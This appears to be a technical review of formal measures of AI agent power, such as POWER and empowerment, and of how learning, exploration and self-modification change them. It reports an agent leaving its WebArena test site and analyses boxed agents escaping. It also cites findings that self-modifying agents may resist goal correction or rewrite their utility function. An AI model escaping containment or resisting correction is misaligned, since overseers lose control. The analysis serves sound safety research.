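The evidence on paraphrased text is less consistent. When another language model rewords the descriptions, EELMA's typical error in the main results is 0.048 bits in the grid and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 for direct counting. But in an appendix, EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi is only 0.025 bits, while the true average is 0.295. That 0.270-bit gap is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, so the claim that EELMA is robust to paraphrasing is more convincing for the grid.

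### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its domains. On GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which counts a success for less the longer it takes. In the shop itself there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited.

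The high correlations are based on only four models per domain and on discounted reward. On Reddit, o3 solved 18 of 105 tasks, GPT-4o solved 15 of 106, and GPT-4o-mini solved 5 of 106. Their effective empowerment was 0.39, 0.71 and 0.42 bits, respectively, so o3 solved the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment of the three. It took longer than GPT-4o to solve them, which lowers its discounted reward, but for many purposes an agent that succeeds slowly is still more powerful than one that fails.

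Qwen scored about as high on Reddit as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but did poorly at the tasks. In 43 of 106 trajectories it left the imitation website, mostly for the real one, which greatly increased the variety of pages it reached. Song and colleagues consider the score artificially inflated. It is certainly misleading as a measure of competence at the assigned tasks, but it is less clearly wrong as a measure of power, since an agent that can leave its test environment can reach more states.

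τ-bench tests agents on customer-service requests that require software tools. On the airline tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7%, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages, and EELMA counted these as effects of the agent's actions. That is the coin-tossing visitor's problem in practice.

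The most suggestive result comes from a test in which Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones, even though logging in earned no reward. Effective empowerment distinguishes the right password from a wrong one because only the right one opens up new pages. A list of available actions would not, since typing either is the same kind of action. The difference in scores was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

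Even a perfect estimate would leave out how much the reachable states are worth. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, in which one strong job offer can help more than several poor ones. They add that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence on what other agents believe and do.

### Counting the goals a person can achieve

Heitzig and Potham bring goals back but keep the logarithm. They want a machine to increase people's power without having to guess what anyone wants, so they need a measure that covers many possible goals and allows for human error. A goal *g* is a set of states that the person might want to reach, and *V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person reaches it from *s* when trying to. The person's power in bits is

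$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can achieve any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, as with empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent ζ penalises unreliable success. Heitzig and Potham choose a value above 1 and use 2 in their simulation. Suppose there are two doors, and each leads at random to one of its own two rooms, making four rooms in all. A person can reach any given room with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and *W* is 0 bits. Two reliable doors would give 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

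Suppose each end state is one goal in the environment with five end states. The partly informed agent can reach three of them from the start, two from the left junction and one from the right, so *W* is 1.58, 1 and 0 bits. For the fully informed agent, *W* is 2.32, 1 and 1.58 bits. *W* ranks the junctions correctly for each agent, as suboptimal POWER does. The two measures are closely related when ζ = 1. If γ is also 1, the sum inside the logarithm is the number of goals multiplied by the average success rate, and that success rate is suboptimal POWER when each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its end state.

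*W* depends on a model of how the person behaves. With some probability, the person follows a habit or social norm. Otherwise, the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's estimated chance of leading to the goal. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person approaches perfect rationality.

Suppose a machine offers someone *k* buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. The person presses the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), which falls as *k* rises. Calculus then gives the best number of buttons as

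$$k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number of buttons is 19. Two buttons give the person 0.86 bits, 19 give 2.40, and 100 give only 1.51. Empowerment would keep rising, from 1 bit to 4.25 and then 6.64, even though a person with 100 buttons would press the wrong one most of the time.

Knowledge also affects *W*. Suppose a robot can do either of two tasks and a person can press either of two buttons. If the robot secretly decides which button triggers which task, the person can only guess, so each goal succeeds with probability 1/2 and *W* is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying the labels, *W* approaches 1 bit for a rational person. The physical connection between buttons and tasks is the same in both cases, and so is the empowerment.

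Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a fully rational person, with ζ = 1 and one goal per outcome, empowerment is never higher than *W*. On the dark landing, for example, empowerment is 0.53 bits and *W* is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85. For a bounded person, empowerment can exceed *W*, as it does with the unlabelled buttons.

A serious weakness of the model of human error is that it makes a mistake less likely when more value would be lost, but leaves out how hard the right action is to find. Suppose one of 10,000 codes is right, and the model assigns it its true value of 1 and the others 0. With β = 10, a person who has never seen the right code types it at the first attempt with probability 0.69. A version for people who observe only part of the world avoids this by averaging each action's value over the states that the person considers possible, which makes all the codes look equally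 good. That works for a hidden code but doesn't help in chess, where the whole board is visible. The modeller would have to set β lower in difficult positions, which is possible within the theory, but the theory includes no method for determining the right value.

In a simulation, a robot that aimed to increase *W* shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that *W* can guide useful behaviour in a simple case, but nobody has yet checked it against what real people can do.

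| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | A model of the environment, a goal distribution, a discount rate and the optimal values | Whether the agent could find the best policy |
| Suboptimal POWER | A goal distribution, a discount rate and the agent's policy for each goal | Agents that cannot accept new goals |
| Empowerment | A model of the environment, a list of actions, a choice of sensors and a horizon | Whether the agent could find the right actions, and how good the outcomes are |
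| Impoverished empowerment | The same, with a limit on how many sequences the agent keeps | The cost of searching for the sequences |
| Feasible empowerment | The same as empowerment, with action costs and an initial budget | The cost of working out what to do, and plans that react to events |
| Effective empowerment | Trajectories from the agent under varied goals, and a discount rate | Competence in agents that always act the same way, and whether varied actions serve a goal |
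| Heitzig and Potham's human power | A model of the environment, a set of possible goals and a model of human error | How hard the right action is to find, unless the modeller adjusts for it |

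## How does an agent's power change as it learns?

In the environment with five end states, suboptimal POWER at the start state rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6 as the agent learns more about the environment. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's power increases as it learns more about its environment and improves *pol*, the function that returns its policy for each goal. Power does increase when *pol* improves, almost by definition, but learning doesn't always improve *pol*.

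Suppose pol′ replaces pol, and from state *s* the new policy for every goal *R* is worth at least as much as the old one:

$$V^{\text{pol}'}_R(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;V^{\text{pol}}_R(s,\gamma)\quad\text{for every }R.$$

Averaging over goals preserves the inequality, so suboptimal POWER at *s* cannot fall. It can also rise even when some policies get worse, if the gains on other goals outweigh the losses. But if "improving pol" just means raising the average, the claim that improving pol raises power is trivially true.

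The condition applies to each state separately. A visitor who learns where the upstairs doors lead gains power in the hall and on the landing, but not in the cellar, where there is no choice to make.

### Learning that lowers power

Suppose two actions lead to two different end states, whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random averages a reward of 1/2, and one that knows which action leads where averages 2/3. If the agent mixes up the two actions, it always ends up in the state it likes less and averages 1/3. An agent that goes from knowing nothing to being confidently wrong therefore loses a third of its power.

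True evidence can have this effect too. Suppose a visitor on the landing sees someone carry an easel through the left-hand door and concludes that it leads to the studio, when the painter is in fact moving out to the terrace. If evidence of this kind points the right way with probability *q*, visitors who rely on it average

$$q\cdot\tfrac23+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{1+q}{3},$$

which is above 1/2 whenever *q* is above 1/2. With *q* = 0.9 the average is 0.63, but one visitor in ten still drops to 1/3.

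Better planning can also lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent believes that each of the two actions has the other's effect. If it plans so badly that its choices are effectively random, it scores 1/2. As its planning improves, it acts on its wrong beliefs more consistently, and its score falls towards 1/3.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use a decomposition that explains why. Write *V* for a policy's true value and $\hat V$ for its value in the agent's model of the environment. If π\* is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one the agent picks, the agent's loss is

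$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The first bracket is how much the model undervalues the best policy, and the last is how much it overvalues the chosen one. The middle bracket depends on how well the agent plans within its model. Suppose the goal gives one end state a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the agent with swapped actions chooses at random, its loss per step is 1 − 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. If it plans perfectly, its loss is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Better planning lowers the middle bracket by 1/2 but raises the last by 1, because the agent now picks the policy that its model overvalues most.

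Learning can also improve performance on one goal while reducing power over the rest. Suppose a visitor enters the room they intend nine times out of ten, which gives a suboptimal POWER of 0.63. Someone then trains them only to reach the studio, until they go there every time, whatever they are asked to do. Their success at reaching the studio rises from 90% to 100%, but their power falls to 1/2, a loss that the training score doesn't show.

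### Better policies or a better position

Turner and colleagues add that a bounded agent can gain power either by improving pol or by moving to a state where its suboptimal POWER is higher. When an agent does both, how much of the gain is attributed to each can depend on the order of the two changes.

Suppose the partly informed agent, which knows how to reach A, B and E, starts at the left junction with a score of 2/3. It ends up at the right junction knowing how to reach every end state, with a score of 3/4, so its power has risen by 1/12.

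| Order | Due to learning | Due to moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, then moves | 0 | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| Moves, then learns | +1/4 | −1/6 | +1/12 |

Learning how to reach C and D doesn't change the agent's score at the left junction, which leads to neither, but raises it from 1/2 to 3/4 at the right junction. Moving to the right junction lowers the score of an agent that can reach only E from there and raises the score of one that can reach all three end states. The order of learning and moving makes a difference because learning changes the score by a different amount at each junction.

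Learning and moving can also substitute for each other, so that whichever comes first produces the whole gain in POWER. Suppose a prison cell has a coded lock and opens onto the landing, and only the studio and the terrace ever have any reward. With γ = 1, a prisoner who doesn't know the code has a suboptimal POWER of practically 0, compared with 2/3 on the landing. If a friend tells the prisoner the code, the prisoner gains 2/3 by learning it, and walking out adds nothing. If a guard lets the prisoner out first, the whole gain comes from moving, and learning the code afterwards adds nothing.

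One could average the results from the two orders. In the junction example, this attributes +1/8 to learning and −1/24 to moving. The average is a fair way to divide the credit if nobody knows the order, but it doesn't match the result from either order. If the agent learned while moving, there may be no clear order.

Suboptimal POWER equals POWER minus the shortfall, and POWER depends only on the agent's position, so another option is to attribute the change in POWER to moving and the change in the shortfall to learning. This gives the same result whether moving or learning is counted first, but it values a move by its worth to an optimal agent. If the partly informed agent goes right without learning anything, its POWER rises by 1/12 and its shortfall rises by 1/4. The method would count the first change as a gain from moving and the second as a larger loss from learning, even though the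 agent neither learned nor forgot anything.

### Exploring before the goal is known

Jin and colleagues provide a guarantee that learning will make the shortfall small. In their *reward-free exploration*, the agent first explores without any reward, for a number of episodes of *H* steps each, and records what happens. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it has to find a good policy from its records without exploring further. Their method works as follows:

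1. For each state and each step of the episode, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. On arrival, the agent picks its next action at random.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection, and record every transition.
3. Estimate each transition's probability from how often it occurred.
4. When a goal arrives, plan as if the estimates were correct.

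The temporary rewards matter because random wandering can take exponentially long to reach distant states. Suppose each of twenty rooms in a row has two doors, one leading onward and the other back to the start. A random walker gets through all twenty about once in a million attempts, while an explorer who remembers each mistake needs at most 21 attempts.

With enough data, the model's estimate of any policy's value is within a small error ε of the truth, for every reward function at once. The first and last brackets of the decomposition are then at most ε each. If the planner is also accurate to within ε, the total loss is at most 3ε, and collecting more data lowers this to any chosen level. If the total loss over an episode is at most ε, the shortfall per step is at most ε/*H* for every goal, and so on average for any goal distribution. The guarantee holds with high probability, even for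 goals that an adversary designs after exploration.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, an agent that can see its current state, rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities that stay the same from one episode to the next. It also assumes that each episode starts afresh, wherever the last one ended. The guarantee covers only the shortfall measured from the start of an episode, so the shortfall can remain large in states the agent rarely reaches. Exploration teaches the agent about its environment but doesn't remove limits on its planning, so it wouldn't help a weak chess player who already knows the rules.

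If the environment has *S* states and *A* actions, the main term in Jin and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes is

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

multiplied by a constant and logarithmic factors. Later methods reduced *H*⁵ to *H*³. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that no method can do better than *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² in general, up to such factors, when transition probabilities may vary from one step of the episode to the next.

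These are worst-case figures. For the house, with five states, two actions, three steps and an error of 0.1 per step, the improved formula gives 15,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors. But three trips are enough to reveal the whole house, because each door leads to the same place every time. The formula's figure is higher because it also covers environments with random outcomes, where the agent must repeat each action many times to estimate its effects.

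An agent needs about *S* times as many episodes to prepare for every possible goal as to learn to achieve one known goal. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) consider an agent between these extremes, which knows a list of *M* goals before it explores. Their method needs about *SAH*³ log *M*/ε² episodes, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. A record of where an action leads is useful for every goal, so the number of episodes grows with log *M* instead of *M*, as it would if the agent learned each goal separately. For the 2,100 goals in the earlier sampling example, log *M* is only about 7.6. Beyond roughly *e*^*S* goals, preparing for every possible goal takes fewer episodes.

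### Why the guarantee is useless with too many actions

All the bounds for general environments grow in proportion to the number of actions. Turner and colleagues' environment has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, so the guarantee takes effect only after more episodes than anyone could ever run. Learning can take far fewer episodes than the upper bound, as it did in the house, so this bound doesn't prove that learning is impossible. The general lower bounds don't prove it either, because they apply only when the number of states is at least a constant multiple of log₂ *A*. Here log₂ *A* is about 33 billion, and the environment has eight states.

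The agent can try only one action at the right junction per episode, and it learns nothing from a failed action about which of the others leads to C. So it must try about half of all the actions to have an even chance of serving a goal that rewards only C.

Jin and colleagues ignore states that are hard to reach. They call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, which they set to ε/(2*SH*²). There are *SH* combinations of state and step, and missing one loses at most *H* in reward, so ignoring all the insignificant ones loses at most *SH* · δ · *H* = ε/2. But C is significant, because the policy that takes the one right action reaches it with certainty. The definition takes a maximum over all policies, as POWER does, so it does not exclude states that are easy to reach but hard to find.

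However, the agent can gain most of its power without the guarantee. Twenty random episodes have a more than 99% chance of finding A, B and E, and finding them leaves a shortfall of only 1/12 at the start. Reward-free exploration gives a much stronger guarantee of a small loss on *every* goal, including those that reward only C or D.

A large number of actions is less of a problem if they follow a pattern. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) notes that learning becomes intractable as states and actions multiply unless the environment has further structure. The paper considers environments whose transition probabilities combine *d* known features with unknown weights. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the number of episodes needed grows with *d*²/ε², regardless of the number of actions. Feedback on partial progress can also help. Finding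 a ten-digit code can take ten billion tries, but a hundred are enough if the lock clicks at each correct digit. Turner and colleagues' environment gives no such feedback.

### Does a plan to escape already count as power?

In the discussion of the 2020 talk that TurnTrout posted, Rob Miles asked how power can ever change over time. An agent in a box, a restricted environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world, seems to gain power by getting out. But Miles suggested that if the agent can already think of a good plan for getting out, it already has that power in a sense.

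Suboptimal POWER largely supports this suggestion. Suppose the way out of the box leads to the landing, and again only the studio and the terrace have any reward. If the agent has a plan that takes *k* steps and works with probability *p*, and a failure leaves it in the box for good, its suboptimal POWER inside is

$$p\,\gamma^k\cdot\tfrac23.$$

When γ = 0.99, an agent with a ten-step plan that is certain to get it outside has a power of 0.60, nearly as much as the 0.67 it would have if it were already outside. The difference comes from discounting over the ten steps.

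For an optimal agent, one can prove something more general. For any goal, the best it can do from *s* is at least as good as taking some particular action and doing its best afterwards. At γ = 1 the reward of the next step alone makes no difference, so averaging over goals gives

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,1)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',1)\big]\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

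When γ = 1, no action can raise expected POWER, so an action that seeks POWER can only preserve more of it than the alternatives would. When γ is below 1, an action can raise expected POWER by at most 1−γ if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A bounded agent can fail to make a move that would increase its power. For example, a prisoner who never thinks of trying the handle has a suboptimal POWER of 0 in an unlocked cell and 2/3 outside it. Opening the door would raise the prisoner's POWER, but pol doesn't return a policy that opens it.

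Turner agreed with Miles that this is a serious issue for definitions based on optimal value. He explained that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future shouldn't expect to gain power on average, because of *conservation of expected evidence*. It can still gain or lose power when something surprises it. For example, an agent that thinks getting out is too hard won't see itself as much more powerful until someone lets it out.

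### Conservation of expected evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the principle for a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, which may or may not turn up:

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E).$$

The left side is the agent's probability now, and the right side is the average of its possible later probabilities. If the agent expected its confidence to rise on average, it should already be more confident. The principle is more usually called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, according to LessWrong's reference entry.

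Suppose the agent in the box thinks there is a 10% chance that a vent leads outside. Tapping the vent will make a hollow sound with probability 0.9 if it leads outside and 0.2 if it doesn't. The agent should therefore expect a hollow sound 27% of the time, which would raise its estimate to 33%. The other 73% of the time, its estimate would fall to 1.4%. Weighted by how often they occur, these two estimates average 10%. If the vent is the only way out and the agent loses nothing by trying it, the agent's estimate of its own power at γ = 1 is 2/3 of the probability it gives to the vent leading outside, so that estimate also stays the same on average, at about 0.07.

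Now suppose there are two vents, exactly one of which leads outside, and the agent can enter only one. It considers them equally likely to lead outside, so it picks one at random and has a suboptimal POWER of 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3. If tapping always identifies the correct vent, its suboptimal POWER after tapping will be 2/3. The agent can predict this doubling even though its beliefs are consistent. Its probability that the left vent leads outside goes from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, which averages 1/2, as the law requires. But its power depends on the *larger* of the two vents' probabilities, which always rises from 1/2 to 1.

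Yudkowsky's formulation is about confidence in "a fixed proposition", but "my current policies would get me out" becomes a different proposition when the policies change. Turner's answer therefore doesn't apply to suboptimal POWER with the agent's current pol. An agent can reasonably expect to learn and so become more powerful.

The answer works better for a measure that includes the agent's future learning. One can include this learning in the definition by making the agent's memory part of the state, so that "in the box, having tapped" and "in the box, not having tapped" are different states. Pol then stays fixed and returns one policy for both, such as tapping first and then entering the right vent. The agent's suboptimal POWER is 2/3 before it taps, after it taps and when it reaches the landing. On this measure, the agent has the power to get out even before it has a plan, because it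 is going to find one.

Even with this measure, power can change predictably. When a visitor on the landing who wants to paint goes into the studio, their suboptimal POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because they can't leave. They expected this and lost nothing they cared about. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, its expected success at its *own* goal doesn't change predictably, apart from discounting. Suboptimal POWER can, because it averages over all the goals the agent might have had.

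### Actual and believed power

In Turner's example of the agent that someone lets out, getting out is too hard for the agent, and the agent also believes that it is. Suppose a guard is certain to open the box tomorrow, and the agent doesn't expect this but will walk out when it happens. At γ = 1, the agent's actual suboptimal POWER today is 2/3, because the definition uses the environment's true transition probabilities, which include the guard's behavior. The agent believes its power is 0. When the door opens, its believed power rises to match its actual power, which is still 2/3.

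An agent can also overestimate its power, like the visitor who wrongly believes the cellar has a second exit. Looking for the exit corrects the belief without changing what the visitor could do.

Conservation of expected evidence applies only to the agent's own expectations. Someone who knows that the guard is coming can predict that the agent's believed power will rise, even if the agent has drawn every correct inference from what it knows. Whether a box is secure therefore depends on the agent's actual power, including the effects of future learning, because an agent that sincerely reports no way out may still be about to discover one.

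Including future learning brings back the original problem unless the measure accounts for time. The prisoner who tries one ten-digit code a second is certain to get out eventually, though it may take centuries. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of escaping, so his suboptimal POWER is 2/3, the same as if he knew the code. With γ = 0.99 per second, his POWER is less than one hundred-millionth.

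## Can a bounded agent gain power by improving itself?

An agent can deliberately improve itself by studying, practising, building a tool or rewriting its own program, instead of waiting for experience to make it more capable. This usually takes time, so the gain has to outweigh the delay.

### When study pays

Suppose an agent can walk into any of three rooms and stay there, so its suboptimal POWER is 3/4. There are also two locked rooms. If the agent first spends *m* steps in a library, where it earns nothing whatever its goal, it learns to open both and can then choose among five rooms, which is worth 5/6. The delay multiplies that by γ^*m*, so studying is worthwhile if

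$$\gamma^m\cdot\tfrac56>\tfrac34,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad\gamma^m>0.9.$$

At γ = 0.99 this allows at most 10 steps of study, and at γ = 0.999 it allows 105.

This calculation assumes that the agent studies whatever its goal. A more sensible agent would study only when a locked room is worth the wait. Let *x* be the best reward among the three open rooms, *y* the better reward of the two locked ones, and *g* = γ^*m*. The agent studies if *gy* is greater than *x*, and its average over goals is

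$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x,gy)\big]=1-\int_0^g z^3\Big(\frac zg\Big)^2dz-\int_g^1 z^3\,dz=\frac34+\frac{g^4}{12}.$$

With ten steps of study at γ = 0.99, the agent that always studies scores 0.754, while the selective one scores 0.806 and studies for only about 30% of goals. The selective agent never scores below 3/4, however long the study takes. If its policies include the choice of whether to study, its suboptimal POWER includes the benefit before it studies, as with any other planned learning.

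But the selective agent has to know how long the study will take. If it expects 5 steps and the study takes 50, it studies for many goals that don't justify the delay. Its score then falls to 0.72, which is lower than if it had never studied. With a correct estimate, it would have scored 0.76.

The general difficulty with self-improvement is that the agent has to judge an improvement using the abilities it wants to improve. Better policies can raise its score at a given state by at most its shortfall there, so the agents that currently choose worst can gain the most.

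### Free information

According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent in Leonard Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting evidence to ignoring it when the evidence takes no resources to collect. This might suggest that an agent could never expect to lose by studying if study used no resources. Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good's result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

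Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the proof. An agent must choose an act *a* from a menu *M*, and the act pays *a*(*h*) if hypothesis *h* is true. Before choosing, the agent can find out which of several mutually exclusive observations *p* is the case. Good's theorem follows from the inequality

$$\sum_p\max_{a\in M}\sum_h P(h\text{ and }p)\,a(h)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in M}\sum_p\sum_h P(h\text{ and }p)\,a(h).$$

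On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each observation, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. The agent on the left could also pick that same act every time, so looking first is at least as good. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can choose a different tax regime for each state, which can do at least as well as one that must impose the same regime everywhere.

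One of their examples is a bet on the horse Red Rum, in which the agent gains a dollar if the horse wins and loses a dollar otherwise. If the horse has a 40% chance of winning, an agent with no further information does best not to bet. A tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 70% of the time after such a forecast and 10% of the time otherwise. An agent that listens to the tipster will bet only after a forecast of a win, and its expected profit is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20.

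The proof assumes that looking takes no time or money, but a bounded agent needs time even to think about an observation. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't affect the events the agent is betting on, that the agent updates its probabilities correctly, that it then chooses the best act, and that it knows in advance that it will do both.

Bounded agents often fail to update correctly. Suppose the tipster is only tossing a coin, but the agent trusts every forecast. It then bets half the time on a horse with a 40% chance and loses 10 cents on average, when it would have lost nothing by ignoring the tipster. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by John Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to such errors, including forgetfulness, wishful thinking and lack of imagination.

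Ahmed and Salow argue that limited eyesight can make an agent fail even if it reasons perfectly. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An agent that glances at the clock can tell the direction only to within one place. It can bet on "odd" or "even", and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before the agent looks, each bet has a one-half chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent gives "even" a two-thirds chance of winning and buys that bet, which loses because 53 is odd. A glance leads the agent to buy the losing bet at every other position too, so looking is certain to lose it 60 cents.

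The example assumes that the observer can't work out exactly what the glance has revealed. Otherwise the observer could infer that the hand is at 53, since only that position would leave those three possibilities. Some philosophers reject this assumption. The example also fails if the observer gives the central position most of the probability. With 80% on 53 and 10% on each neighbour, the observer would correctly buy "odd".

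Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only part of self-improvement. The agent in the proof gets new information and applies a decision rule that was perfect from the start, whereas an agent that rewrites its own program changes the rule itself.

### Choosing a successor

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that can do this. At each step *t* it chooses a pair,

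$$a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1}),$$

where $\check a_t$ is an ordinary action in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will make the next choice, including the choice of the policy after that. An agent leaves itself alone by choosing its current policy again. Policies in this model can depend on everything the agent has seen, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A program that learns to play a game changes its moves as it goes along but follows one rule throughout.

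How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *ignorant* if it ignores the effects of self-modification and predicts the future as if it will always follow its present policy. Such an agent sees no difference between possible successors, and might pick a disastrous one by accident.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment, so it does best by adopting a goal that everything satisfies. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. The program then gets a perfect score however it plays, so it has no further reason to play well.

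A *realistic* agent predicts what its successor would do and judges the result by its present goals. If the chess program were realistic, it would keep its utility function, because a successor with the new one would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by its original goals in the situations the agent actually reaches.

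If a successor would act badly after some observation, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal policy must therefore choose a successor that is also optimal, and the same argument applies to that successor's own choice. The proof doesn't limit how a successor would behave in situations that never arise.

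Self-modification is therefore harmless to a perfect optimiser but nearly useless, because the first policy was already the best one and no successor can do better at the goal. At most, a rewrite might save computation while leaving behaviour much the same.

The theorem guarantees that self-modification won't worsen the agent's performance at its own goal, but the agent can still lose power. A visitor on the landing who wants only to paint could adopt the policy "go into the studio, whatever anyone asks". This is no worse by the visitor's own standards, so it is consistent with the theorem, but the visitor's suboptimal POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility, and that it will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal.

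### Small errors that grow

No bounded agent starts with an optimal policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the theorem if the agent chooses slightly wrongly. Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1−γ). At the start, its expected total is within ε of the best possible. (Here ε limits the whole total, whereas Turner's ε in the second section limits the average loss per step.)

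They prove that by step *t*, the agent's expected future utility can be lower than under its original policy by as much as about

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ from step *t* onward counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ when measured from the start. The original agent can tolerate a loss of up to ε, measured from the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). The loss can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the maximum total utility.

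With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent starts within 0.01 of a possible total of 10. The bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps, passing 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches its cap of 10 at about step 67. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches its cap of 100 at about step 918.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. The agent has two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each of its policies selects a slightly different policy to follow it. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies press the good button, and every policy from the 67th on presses the bad one. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the original agent is within its permitted error. From step 67 onwards, the agent earns nothing.

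An agent can deteriorate this way without modifying itself. A fixed policy of pressing the good button 66 times and the bad button ever after would score exactly the same, and would also be within 0.01 of the best total at the start. Tětek and colleagues contrast the self-modifying agent with one whose unmodified policy stays within ε of the best in *every* later situation. Such an agent can't deteriorate if it keeps that policy, but it can if it is free to replace it. So an agent can lose this guarantee by changing itself, but an agent that never changes itself doesn't automatically have it.

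Errors in knowledge behave differently. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount rate that is too low. For these agents, the largest possible loss doesn't grow with time. If the utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

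which is 0.2 in the running example. If the beliefs put probabilities on the next observation that are wrong by up to 0.01, the bound is about 1.65.

An agent that plans perfectly but misjudges the value of any policy by at most *e* loses at most 2*e*, by the decomposition in the previous section. The theorem about realistic agents also applies to it, because it optimises perfectly. It never adopts a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standards, and those standards stay the same.

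These bounds don't rank the two kinds of agent. The bound for the agent that chooses slightly wrongly is 0.01 at step 1, and it passes 0.2 only at step 30 and 1.65 only at step 50. Also, an error of 0.01 in a probability isn't the same size as an error of 0.01 in total utility.

A worst-case bound also doesn't show what usually happens. Tětek and colleagues say their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this badly. The agent with two buttons makes its errors in the most damaging order, while real errors might partly cancel out. Their model also lets the agent make any change to itself at any step, and it includes no people who notice the decline and repair the agent. The agent doesn't reason explicitly about its own unreliability either, and doing so might make it more cautious about changing itself.

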